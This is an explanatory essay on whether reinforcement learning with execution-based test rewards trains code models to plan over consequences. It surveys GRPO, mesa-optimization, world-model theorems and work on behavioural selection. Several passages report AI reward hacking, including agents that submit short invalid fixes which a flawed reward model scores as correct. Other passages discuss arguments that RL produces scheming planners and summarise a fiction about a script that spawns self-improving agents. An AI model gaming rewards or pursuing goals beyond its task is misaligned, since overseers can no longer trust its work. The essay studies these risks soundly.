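# Whether rewarding code models for what their programs do trains them to plan over consequences

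## How code models are trained on the results of running their code

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers first train it to predict text, much of it source code. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks, a computer runs what it wrote, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A score that depends on what happens when the code or commands run is an execution-based reward. When a program can check the score, as with test results or exact answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

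Because the reward depends on what the code does, this training might produce models that predict the effects of their code and choose what to write based on those predictions. It might also produce models that are very good at writing programs to a specification, regardless of the programs' other effects. The training method does not determine which of these happens, but it does determine what can influence the model.

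### One training step

A training step begins with a task that a computer can grade. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 such tasks from open-source projects. For each task, an AI agent chose a working feature, deleted its core code and wrote a description of what the feature should do. The model being trained receives the description and the incomplete project, and must restore the feature. The tests stay outside its environment until it has finished. Ye and colleagues also checked every task in six fresh containers. The tests had to fail in both containers that held the incomplete project and pass in all four that held the original code.

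The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. The software samples outputs according to those probabilities, so repeated attempts at one task yield different programs, and the training depends on that variation. One attempt, from the prompt until the software computes the reward, is called an episode (many papers write "rollout"). The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Ye and colleagues sampled 32.

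Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where code run during training cannot affect outside systems. According to *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026), the system creates and prepares the environment, executes each command and returns the result, then preserves, resets or discards the environment so that one attempt cannot contaminate another or distort its reward. Graviet and colleagues, who work for a sandbox vendor, were mainly interested in speed. They found that an episode of 150 commands took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds of sandbox time depending on the type of sandbox, a difference of 5,316 worker-hours over a million episodes. The clean-up matters more to the question of consequences, because whatever the code did to its surroundings is normally gone afterwards, and only effects reflected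 in the score can influence the model.

Next comes the score. A test reward is an execution-based reward that depends only on which automated tests the finished code passes. Suppose a task has K tests and a program passes k of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare the two usual forms:

- all-or-nothing: reward = 1 if k = K, and 0 otherwise
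- fraction passed: reward = k / K

A program that passes 9 tests out of 10 earns 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.9 under the fraction rule. Li and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters under both rules, with 768 updates per run, and found no reliable gain from the extra information in the fraction. In their main comparison, the fraction rule sped up early learning, but by the end the model trained with it solved 40.9% of held-out problems on one try, compared with 40.6% for the model trained with the all-or-nothing rule. With 16 tries, the fraction rule led to 55.6% solved and the all-or-nothing rule to 57.6%. They argue that this is because the number of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. For example, a brute-force shortcut can pass most tests, while a program that needs only one small fix can fail many of them.

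The last part of the step is the update. Policy gradient methods make outputs more likely when they scored above average and less likely when they scored below. Many current systems use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which "average" means the average of all the sampled attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is its reward, m the mean reward of the group and s the group's standard deviation.

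If 2 of 8 sampled programs pass under the all-or-nothing rule, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

For each program yᵢ written in answer to task x, the software then computes the change to the model's weights that would make that program more probable, and multiplies it by the program's advantage. Adding these up gives the direction of the update:

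Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π is the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* adds a clip, which limits how much changing an output's probability can increase the objective in one update, and a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an output. A pointless comment in a passing program therefore gets the same +1.73 as the line that made it pass. Training distinguishes the two only over many samples, because pointless comments also appear in failing programs.

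Successes are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If 1 program in 8 passes, its advantage is about +2.65. If none or all pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This is one reason to avoid tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks on which a strong model had both succeeded and failed, but the reason they gave was that uniform results might indicate faulty tests.

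*OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate varies with the size of the group and with how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 in the variance changes the example's advantages to +1.62 and −0.54. Some developers skip the division by s, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. *ExecCritic* (2026) lists this setting for its test-writing agent, and the software company Cursor explains the choice in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by noting that when every attempt in a group is equally correct, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences between them. The division can also hide how far apart programs are when the reward is the fraction of tests passed. If two programs of eight pass 9 tests in 10 and the other six pass 5 in 10, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the two had been fully correct.

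### Where the reward comes from

In the simplest setup, the model writes one program and tests grade it. DeepSeek trained this way on competition problems, using a compiler to check each answer against predefined test cases. The program runs only after the model has finished writing, so the model receives no results during the episode and is affected by them only through the training update.

Coding agents, by contrast, read files, edit them, run commands, and get feedback such as error messages and command output before they act again. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, an episode is a series of actions, each followed by a response from the environment, and the model samples each action based on all the earlier actions and responses. The reward still arrives at the end. In *Li²SAO* (2026), for instance, each task has its own container and the reward is a single pass or fail from the tests.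 *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes such a reward as reliable but coarse, since it cannot give separate credit for steps such as recovering from an error halfway through. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, episodes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length a single final reward is a noisy signal of which decision went wrong.

Developers can also base the reward on deployment metrics, which are measures from real use, such as whether a user keeps an edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses to Cursor's live coding model into a training signal. They give as their reason that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. The code therefore runs in users' actual projects during training.

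### From CodeRL to the coding models of 2026

Most of the method existed by 2022, when *CodeRL*, by Le, Wang and colleagues, treated a language model as a policy and the compiler as its environment. A program scored −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1.0 if it passed every test. The baseline was the score of the program the model produced by always taking its most probable next token, rather than a group average, and training rewarded samples that beat it. The model had 770 million parameters and solved a little over 2% of the problems in APPS, a hard benchmark, on the first try.

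CodeRL also trained a critic, a network separate from the policy that wrote the code, to read a problem and a sampled program and predict whether the program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. The critic's estimates then weighted the updates to the policy. GRPO replaces the learned critic with the group average, so if any part of a GRPO-trained system predicts what a program will do, it has to be the policy itself.

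*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) traces the work that followed. PPO-Coder (2023) added credit for structural similarity to a reference solution because pass-or-fail signals were sparse. RLEF (2024) applied execution feedback to programs that the model revises over several turns. SWE-Gym (2024) and DeepSWE (2025) moved on to repairing bugs in whole repositories, with tests still supplying the main reward. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported large gains in reasoning from applying rule-checked rewards directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples. By October 2026, *MiMo-V2.6* had released for free a small starting model, a set of environments with their checkers, and baseline GRPO results for others to build on.

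The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a fairly complete account of current practice. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The team built a very large set of tasks in two ways. First, they collected pull requests from GitHub that fixed a bug and split each into the broken code, the fix and the tests. An agent then built a container and a script that could distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. Second, they planted bugs in working projects, keeping a bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again. The planted bugs alone produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

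Reinforcement learning comes late in training, after further training on code and on examples of good agent behaviour, and uses both test-based forms. For single programs, the team generated the tests automatically. Internal models proposed several candidate tests, and the team kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most, so a program is in effect judged correct if it does what most model-written solutions do. For repository work, the model acts over many turns and is rewarded for completing the task. It is penalised for running past the turn limit and for malformed tool calls, with the second penalty applied to the offending tokens. The average episode grew from 50 turns to 130 over this training. The team also had to block some forms of reward hacking, in which the model gets a high reward without doing the intended task.

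The Qwen team trained several specialist models, two of them by reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into the released model, which means they trained it to reproduce what the specialists do. Test results therefore affected the released model's training only indirectly. It solves about 71% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues.

### Four questions about a trained model

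Consequentialist planning means choosing an action because one predicts that it will lead to a result one prefers. This definition follows *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, which distinguishes such planning from behavior that looks similar from outside. For example, a program that has learned the video game Pong may just repeat moves that won before, without a model of what happens when the paddle moves. Arbital calls such a system pseudoconsequentialist. Its moves lead to winning only because training kept the moves that won and the game has stayed the same. Natural selection similarly produced spiders' webs that catch prey, without any prediction that they would.

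To say that a code model "optimizes for outcomes" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to take them apart on one task.

An online shop keeps each customer's delivery address in a column of its customer table. The task is to write a migration script that moves the addresses into their own table and deletes the old column. The tests build a toy database of fifty customers in a sandbox, run the script, and check that every address is in the new table, the old column is gone, and no customer is missing. The training system then discards the sandbox.

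The shop's real database has forty million customers. Running the same script there might lock the customer table for twenty minutes, so nobody could check out. A billing program that still reads the old column would start to fail. Some real addresses might be in a format that the toy data lacks, and the script could lose them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls tests partial executable specifications and notes that developers can often revert a failed change. Here they can revert the script in the repository, but they can restore the deleted column only if somebody made a backup.

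By design, training selects behaviour by its results. If 2 of 8 scripts pass, the update makes those two more likely. But these are results in the toy database. A script that copies addresses in small batches, and would leave the real shop open, gets the same advantage of +1.73 as a script that would lock the table, because the tests don't measure either effect. The training process does this kind of outcome optimization, which doesn't yet show what happens inside the model.

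To predict what its code will do, a model needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict how a situation changes after an action. Such a model might copy a column of addresses before deleting it because it predicts that the reverse order would destroy the addresses. Another model might use the same order only because nearly every migration script in its training text does. Both would produce the same script and receive the same reward.

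A model could correctly predict, when asked, that a given script will lock the table, and still write that script because it did not use the prediction when writing. Arbital's remark about natural selection suggests testing for this by changing the environment. Human genes did not respond at once when people began to use birth control. In the database case, the task could specify that another program keeps writing new addresses to the old column during the migration, so that the familiar script would lose some of them. A model that chooses by predicted results should write a different script if it predicts the loss, while a model that repeats a habit probably will not. But the second model may have another habit for exactly this situation, so one changed script is only weak evidence that a model chooses by predicted results.

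Arbital describes a chess program that searches ahead as a consequentialist, but only about the board. A code model might likewise predict which test a script would fail, choose another script for that reason, and give no weight to anything beyond the test run. Such a model plans, but it is still artifact-focused because it chooses programs by whether they meet their specification, regardless of what running them does to anything else. Another model might choose programs by their effects on the shop's real data or sales. Preferences can also be limited in time, since one that governs a single episode need not carry over to the next task.

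The source of the reward affects which of these results training can select for. If the score included failed checkouts in the week after the migration, the script that copies in batches and the one that locks the table would no longer receive the same reward.

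## The argument that execution rewards select for planners

Several writers on AI safety have argued that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that plan. Most of them had other systems in mind than code models, but the reasoning carries over fairly directly. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Chance does not solve hard programming tasks. If a model solves them regularly, something must explain how it finds programs that work.
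2. The reward depends on what the code does when it runs.
3. Across varied tasks, a policy that predicts the effects of its code and chooses by those predictions earns more reward than a policy that does not.
4. Training makes more likely whatever earns more reward, so it favours the policy that predicts and chooses.

If all four are true, enough training on enough different tasks should produce consequentialist planning, at least over the results that affect the reward. The argument does not establish how far into the world those results extend, or whether the model's preference lasts beyond the task.

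### Why success needs an explanation

Suppose a program requires 100 choices between two plausible options, and only one combination works. Random guessing would find it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training sampled 16 or 32 programs per task, in practice none would ever pass, so the model would learn nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from a model that already succeeds occasionally, and code models get that initial ability from training on text.

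Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), also starts from how unlikely an AI is to succeed by chance. His examples are larger than programming tasks, such as founding and running innovative companies for years or inventing new scientific paradigms. He argues that only two explanations for such feats work in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation, where the system has learned to predict what a skilled human would do and does that.

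Byrnes's warning about planners concerns future AI, especially a "brain-like" kind that would learn a model of the world and plan with it. He credits the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation. He allows that language models may go far beyond human data, but he thinks this would require making them consequentialist. His argument therefore applies to code models only to the extent that training on results gives them abilities they did not get from text.

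Readers of the essay asked why there should be only two explanations. One answer in the comments was that people have looked for decades and found no third method that works. But for code models, a fairly obvious candidate is habits that training kept because they had worked. Byrnes could count these as consequentialism, since the training process searched for them by their results. But that search took place during training, and the finished model may contain only the habits. Because his two explanations concern where a skill came from, they don't establish what the model does when it writes a program.

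A model trained by imitation may also learn to plan. Arbital points out that an AI imitating a human who is planning must represent the planning somewhere inside itself. Programmers plan, and much of what they write records their planning.

In his replies to readers, Byrnes gives a reason to expect the balance to shift toward consequentialism. A system that keeps learning things no human has written down needs a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones, or its errors will compound. He thinks that any such check amounts to an objective function, and that the more the system learns from it, the less influence the human text retains. Test results are one such check. If he is right, the argument for planners gets stronger as developers do more execution-based training, whether or not it holds for current models.

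### What the reward depends on

When a model trains on text, its score depends on the probability it assigns to each next token, not on what the program does when run. An execution-based reward can give different scores to two programs that differ by only one character. In that sense, the second premise is true almost by definition.

However, the premise supports planning only over the test run. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, analyse a hypothetical coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that rates outputs. They point out that an agent that cared only about passing correct tests would not get the highest reward, because it could gain more by also passing the erroneous tests and getting a higher score from the reward model. The reward depends on how the agent's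 actions affect the graders, which miss effects such as the locked customer table in the database example. To support planning beyond the test run, the argument would need a different reward.

### When searching pays better than habit

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the fullest discussion of it is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, or it could run its own search, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer.

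Their main reason for expecting search is variety in the tasks. They offer a toy model in which training has a fixed budget of optimization, P, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of remaining options). It can spend the budget on tuning habits or on building a search procedure. Tuning has to be shared among N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy, whereas a search procedure can put its full effort into whichever situation comes up. If x is the amount of search the model does in each situation and f(x) is what it costs to build that ability, training should settle on the x that maximizes

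(P − f(x)) / N + x

For illustration, suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². The best x is then N/2. With 20 kinds of situation, x is 10 and the total is 505 bits per situation, compared with 500 for habits alone, so search adds little. With 200 kinds, x is 100, building search uses the whole budget, and the total is 100 bits per situation, compared with 50 for habits alone.

How this applies to code depends on what counts as a different situation. The Qwen team's planted bugs gave them a huge number of tasks, but N in the toy model counts situations that need *completely* different policies. Repairing an off-by-one error in one project has a lot in common with repairing it in another, so the effective N must be far smaller than the number of tasks, and nobody seems to have a good way of estimating it. The toy model also assumes that search is about equally hard to build however varied the environment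 is. That is doubtful for code, because a search over programs is only as good as the code model's predictions of what they will do, and those predictions have to cover many languages and libraries. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the toy model rests on questionable simplifications.

They list several other conditions. The last column below applies them to code models, which the 2019 paper does not discuss.

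| Condition | Expected effect on search | Situation of code models |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure toward simple solutions | Favours it, since one procedure can replace many memorized answers | Unclear: large networks also have room for many habits |
| Large model capacity | Favours it, since training can reach more kinds of algorithm | Present |
| Memory during the task | Favours it, since the model can store intermediate results | Present: an agent can reread its notes and earlier command output |
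| Tasks that involve modelling people | Favours it, since people plan and the model could reuse the machinery | Present through human-written text |
| Penalty on running time | Disfavours it, since ready-made habits are faster | Mostly weak, such as a penalty for exceeding a turn limit |
| Search supplied from outside | Disfavours it, since less is left for the model to do | Partly present: an agent can run a draft and see what happens |

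In 2019 the authors thought that training would usually favor habits over planning, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. They made exceptions for chess and Go, since the best programs for those games search ahead at every move. A coding agent whose episodes run to hundreds of thousands of tokens uses much more computation per task than most of the networks they had in mind, so it is somewhat closer to the exceptions.

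The last row of the table is important because a model that can try something in a sandbox and undo it can get good results by trial and error, with little foresight. The third premise is therefore most likely to be true where mistakes have serious consequences, or where the model has to commit to a program before seeing it run.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have an internal model of the world. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent able to act and look needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

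Their environment has a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, never acts at random, and receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "reach this state eventually, then that one on the next step", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to a given depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ = 0.1, the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent.

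Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability. For n greater than 1, its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a command sometimes fails, and somebody wants to know how often it works. They give an agent a goal it can meet in two ways: do A first and then have the command work at most k times in 100 runs, or do B first and then have it work more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. If the command works 30% of the time, an ideal agent will pick B for every k up to 29 and A from 30 upward, because "at most k" is the likelier outcome once k reaches 30. The value of k at which the agent switches therefore reveals the success rate. An agent that makes such choices well must have this information in its policy,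 even if its designers never gave it an explicit model.

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. Even an agent a tenth as successful as the best possible one has to be accurate to within about 0.07 at depth 1,000. But for a rare event with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 10 is 0.049, about five times the probability, so an agent could be quite capable and still know nothing useful about the event.

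Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that broke the competence assumption. In a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals. The recovered model's average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as long as the agents did well on average.

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state of its environment, but code models sample their outputs at random and rarely see the whole state of the computer. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The extension to random behaviour requires δ below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be good at fewer goals than the original theorem required.

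Two of the theorem's assumptions may not hold for a code model. The theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at a wide family of goals in one environment, but a test reward usually covers only one goal in each environment, passing the tests. Both versions also assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state. A script that deletes a column with no backup breaks that assumption, and foresight is most desirable before irreversible steps like this.

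A second theorem in the paper by Richens and colleagues covers agents that pursue only one-step goals, which they must reach immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. The only error bound anyone can guarantee is 1, which any estimate of a probability satisfies. Richens and colleagues conclude that these agents don't need a world model, though they may have one anyway.

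The simplest form of test-based training, in which the program runs only after the model has finished writing it, looks a lot like the one-step case. If the whole program counts as one action, the first theorem does not apply. Counting each token as an action gives the episode many steps, but until the program runs, each step only adds a token to the text, and an accurate model of that contains nothing about what the program will do. The theorem is more informative about agents that run one command after another on a computer whose state keeps changing. For single programs, the third premise needs experimental support.

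### Why a world model is not yet a preference

Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only half of consequentialist planning. A world model predicts the results of actions but does not rank them. Planning also requires a goal, which the theorem takes as an input. The same world model would serve an agent asked to keep the shop's checkout working and an agent asked to take it offline. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

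In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), Nagar and Tan found a clear case of unused information in small language models they had trained with GRPO to play tic-tac-toe. They showed the models boards that cannot arise in a legal game. Simple classifiers could perfectly distinguish these boards from legal ones using the models' internal activations at any layer, but the models still answered with ordinary moves.

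In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offers another argument from competence to preference. He defines wanting by behaviour, so that a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition, a coding agent that keeps working until the tests pass wants them to pass while it is working on them. But the definition does not settle whether the agent will want anything once the task ends, and a language model's goal usually comes from the prompt. Soares adds that success in training requires steering toward *some* target, which need not be the one the developers rewarded. So even if an argument for planning is sound, we cannot infer from it what the model plans for.

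*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a piece of fiction by Veedrac, illustrates how much a model can set in motion without any lasting preference. A user has a very capable text-prediction model with no goals of its own and no memory between queries. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short shell script. The script prompts a language model to list ideas for getting paperclips, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

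When run, the script behaves as an agent. It has a stated goal, generates ways to reach it, and acts on them. The user in the story decides not to run it, but Veedrac imagines what might follow if someone did, with copies of the program improving one another until they all coordinate in pursuit of paperclips. The underlying model never has paperclips as a goal. It produced the script because the script was a good answer.

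The story supports the third premise. In Veedrac's reading, the model found a better answer than "buy them online" because it had some idea of what the program would do and how that related to the answer it needed to give. The story doesn't support the idea that a model which chooses this way must care about anything after it has answered. It also shows that the planning may end up in the program rather than in the model, in which case a purely artifact-focused model could still produce something that pursues goals in the world. Because Veedrac made the story up, it is evidence that this could happen, but not of how often it would.

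The published script also has a bug. It misspells the variable that holds each idea when it asks for the code, so it would send the model a request with the idea missing. The command it uses to call the model is also a guess, as Veedrac says. A reader could easily miss the misspelling, but a test run would probably have exposed both errors. Execution-based rewards penalize such mistakes, so they encourage a model to get the effects of its code right as well as its appearance.

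### Whether training finds the planner

Even if a planner would earn more reward, training wouldn't necessarily produce one. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet as Hubinger and colleagues observe, it has produced both plants, which follow fixed routines, and people, who plan.

A policy gradient update strengthens only what the model has tried, and it changes the weights in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues therefore add a condition they call reachability, which requires a path of at least roughly rising performance from the current model to one that searches. This condition could easily fail, because a partly built search procedure may be useless.

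*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar case. Language models had to find a route through a graph in a single forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Models fine-tuned on problems that needed six, seven or eight steps never did better than random guessing, while models fine-tuned on five-step problems learned a strategy that also worked on the longer ones. So the networks could represent a good strategy for the hard problems, but training directly on those problems did not produce it. This limit is less severe for code models, which can usually write out their reasoning. Still, the result shows that the fourth premise can fail even when a better policy exists, and that the order of the tasks can determine whether a model learns that policy.

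There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a planner. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Some pushes cannot be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network had no built-in component for predicting the game and learned from 250 million moves.

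Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. They first trained simple classifiers on the network's activations, which could predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box from it. They then watched the plans develop. In one puzzle, the agent began with an obvious route, dropped it because it could not work, and formed a longer one. Finally, they changed the plan inside the network, and the agent followed the changed plan. This last step tests whether the network uses a prediction or only contains it, and the tic-tac-toe experiment on impossible boards had no equivalent.

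For the argument about code, this is an existence proof that training on reward alone can produce prediction and choices based on it. The conditions were favourable, though. The network ran three rounds of computation before every move, its internal layout matched the grid of the board, and it trained on only one game. Its plans also concerned only the board.

Nagar and Tan found little sign of strategy behind the tic-tac-toe models' large improvement. After training, the models chose a best move in 27 to 76% of positions, compared with 0.4 to 8% for untrained models answering in the same format. In the model the researchers examined most closely, training made the activations sort boards mainly by how far the game had progressed, and only weakly by whether a player had to block or could force a win. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models picked the corresponding move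 only about 57% of the time. The best model's score fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text characters instead of described in words. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had learned to make better use of information already in the prompt.

This is weaker evidence against the argument than it appears. Hubinger and colleagues had named tic-tac-toe as a game that needs no search, since simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, so they would predict a failure to find search there. The reward also compared each move with a list of best moves that the researchers had computed before training by searching the entire game, so the models only had to match the results of that search. Rewarding a model when its program passes tests is different, because no one supplies the right program token by token.

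Language models that act over many steps are closer to the case of interest. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes the usual approach for such agents as fundamentally reactive. It adds training stages that teach a model to simulate and evaluate what would follow from a plan, and reports consistent gains over other training methods on search and mathematics. The gains support the claim that foresight earns more reward, but they also suggest that ordinary training does not reliably produce foresight, since teaching it separately would then have helped less. The experiments did not cover programming, and researchers proposing a new method have some reason to describe existing ones as limited.

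Byrnes is about as confident as anyone that reinforcement learning leads to ruthless planners. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning tends to create models that systematically get high scores, but he grants that the argument isn't airtight, because training in a complex environment doesn't generally find the best possible policy.

Mallen and Shlegeris offer the best reason to think that training will at least lean toward general planning. A model might have many narrow habits, plus some tendency to do whatever it believes will score well. The habits are enough in familiar environments but fail in new ones, where the general tendency still works as long as the model can tell what would score well. Each new environment therefore strengthens the general tendency but not the narrow habits. They compare this to how language models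 learn general patterns in text, because many more examples reinforce a general pattern than a memorized passage. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), warns that the approach leaves out what happens to an AI's motives when it reflects on them, which is an important influence.

The same paper explains why this pressure might not appear. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a separate motivation for each kind would earn as much reward as a general one. The need for speed may also favour separate motivations, since specialized habits take less computation than working out what will score well.

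The third premise blurs the difference between varied tasks and varied incentives. Varied tasks reward a general ability to find programs that work, which may well involve predicting what programs do. It would take varied incentives to reward a general concern with outcomes, and code training has very few of those despite its many tasks. The Qwen team's planted bugs came from many languages and projects, but for every bug, the main way the model could earn reward was to make the tests pass.

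## The argument that test rewards stay narrow

Even if training on test results makes models better at writing programs that work, it may not make them consider the programs' other effects. A simple fact about the training update supports this doubt, though less strongly than it first appears to.

### A checker that never runs the code

In the simplest setup, the model writes one program and stops. As long as the tests give the same result every time, the reward is a fixed function R(x, y) of the prompt x and the program text y. In principle, a second checker could return exactly R(x, y) for every prompt and program without running anything. It could look up the reward in a table with an entry for every program the model might write, though the table would be impossibly large.

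The results of running the code affect the training update only through the advantages, which the software computes from the rewards. The rest of the update depends on the model and the text it wrote. Because the table gives every program the same reward as the tests do, two training runs that start from the same weights and draw the same random numbers would produce identical models, even if one used the tests and the other used the table. If the model trained with tests has a goal that reaches beyond them, running its code did not cause that goal.

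The argument also works for tests that sometimes fail at random, provided the replacement checker reproduces the same randomness. But a coding agent reads error messages and command output before it acts again. The replacement would have to produce those too, so it would be a perfect simulator of the computer.

The reply is that R is an unusual function of the text because it depends on what the program does when run. Suppose one migration script copies the addresses and then deletes the old column, and another contains the same two commands in the opposite order. The texts are almost identical, but the first script earns 1 and the second earns 0, and only their effects on the database explain the difference. Filling in the table of programs and rewards would require running the programs or working out in some other way what they would do. The model cannot store that table, so to do well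 on prompts it has never seen, it needs some way to pick out programs that behave correctly, and predicting their behaviour is one way.

Anyone who relies on the imaginary checker has to accept that a reward can depend on consequences even if no code runs, so either training run might produce a model that predicts test results and chooses programs accordingly. Relying on the reply means accepting that running the code affects training only through the scores. A preference about the real shop's checkout would need some other source, such as the text the model learned from, the prompt, or the way training on toy databases generalizes. Argument alone cannot rule out such generalization, because many different models would score equally well under R, and the equivalence does not determine which of them training produces.

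### Training without running the code

Researchers have tried several replacements for test runs, mostly because running code at scale is slow and expensive. None checks code perfectly, so the rewards differ from test results, and the resulting models may differ from those trained on test runs.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the imaginary checker. Its agent reads and edits real files, but when it tries to run a program, a language model predicts the output. When the agent submits its fix, a second language model predicts the test report and then gives a reward of 0 or 1. Both models were trained on records of real runs, and both receive a correct fix that is hidden from the agent. The best version of the second model agreed with the real tests 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning in this simulated world still raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on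 SWE-bench Verified from 52.0% to 55.0%, as measured by real tests.

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on 5,700 attempts made with real execution and another on 5,700 made in the simulation. The first solved 51.4% of the problems and the second 52.2%. But when they used a reward model that judged fixes without first reasoning through the tests, the agent began submitting short, invalid fixes after about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and the reward model scored them as correct. The equivalence fails in practice if a checker is wrong about programs that the model can find.

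In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer that reads an agent's whole attempt and estimates how likely it is to have fixed the problem. They then used the scorer in reinforcement learning, both alone and together with tests. The combined reward was 1 plus the score if the tests passed and the score alone if they failed, with a deduction of 0.5 for unfinished attempts, so two passing attempts could earn different rewards. Adding the scorer to the tests raised the result on SWE-bench Verified from 51.8% to 54.8%. The scorer alone gave faster progress at first but weaker results later in training.

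On four other benchmarks, the scorer alone did about as well as the tests alone:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and scorer | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Scorer only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

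The poorly calibrated scorer picked the best of several attempts about as well, but its scores were a bad guide to how likely any one attempt was to be right.

These results fit the imaginary checker fairly well, in that a good enough imitation of the tests seems to train a similar model. However, Shum and colleagues labelled the scorer's training examples by running tests, so the results of running code still shaped the reward indirectly.

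*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for how closely its patch resembled the one human developers had merged. A badly formatted answer scored −1. A standard Python tool scored every other answer between 0 and 1, dividing twice the number of matching characters by the total length of both patches.

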